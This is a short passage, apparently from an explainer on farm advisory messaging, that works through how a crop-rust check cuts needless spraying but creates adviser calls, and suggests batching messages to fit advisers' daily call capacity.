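The check reduces needless spraying from 20 farmers to two, but it also produces 26 calls. Eight of those callers have rust, so the adviser should not assume that a plant without visible powder is healthy. If the adviser took as long to respond as ASHABot's nurse-midwives, these eight would wait more than two days while the disease spread. A service that sent the message to 10,000 such farmers could expect about 2,600 calls, so it should find out how many calls its advisers can take in a day and send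 the messages in batches sized to match.
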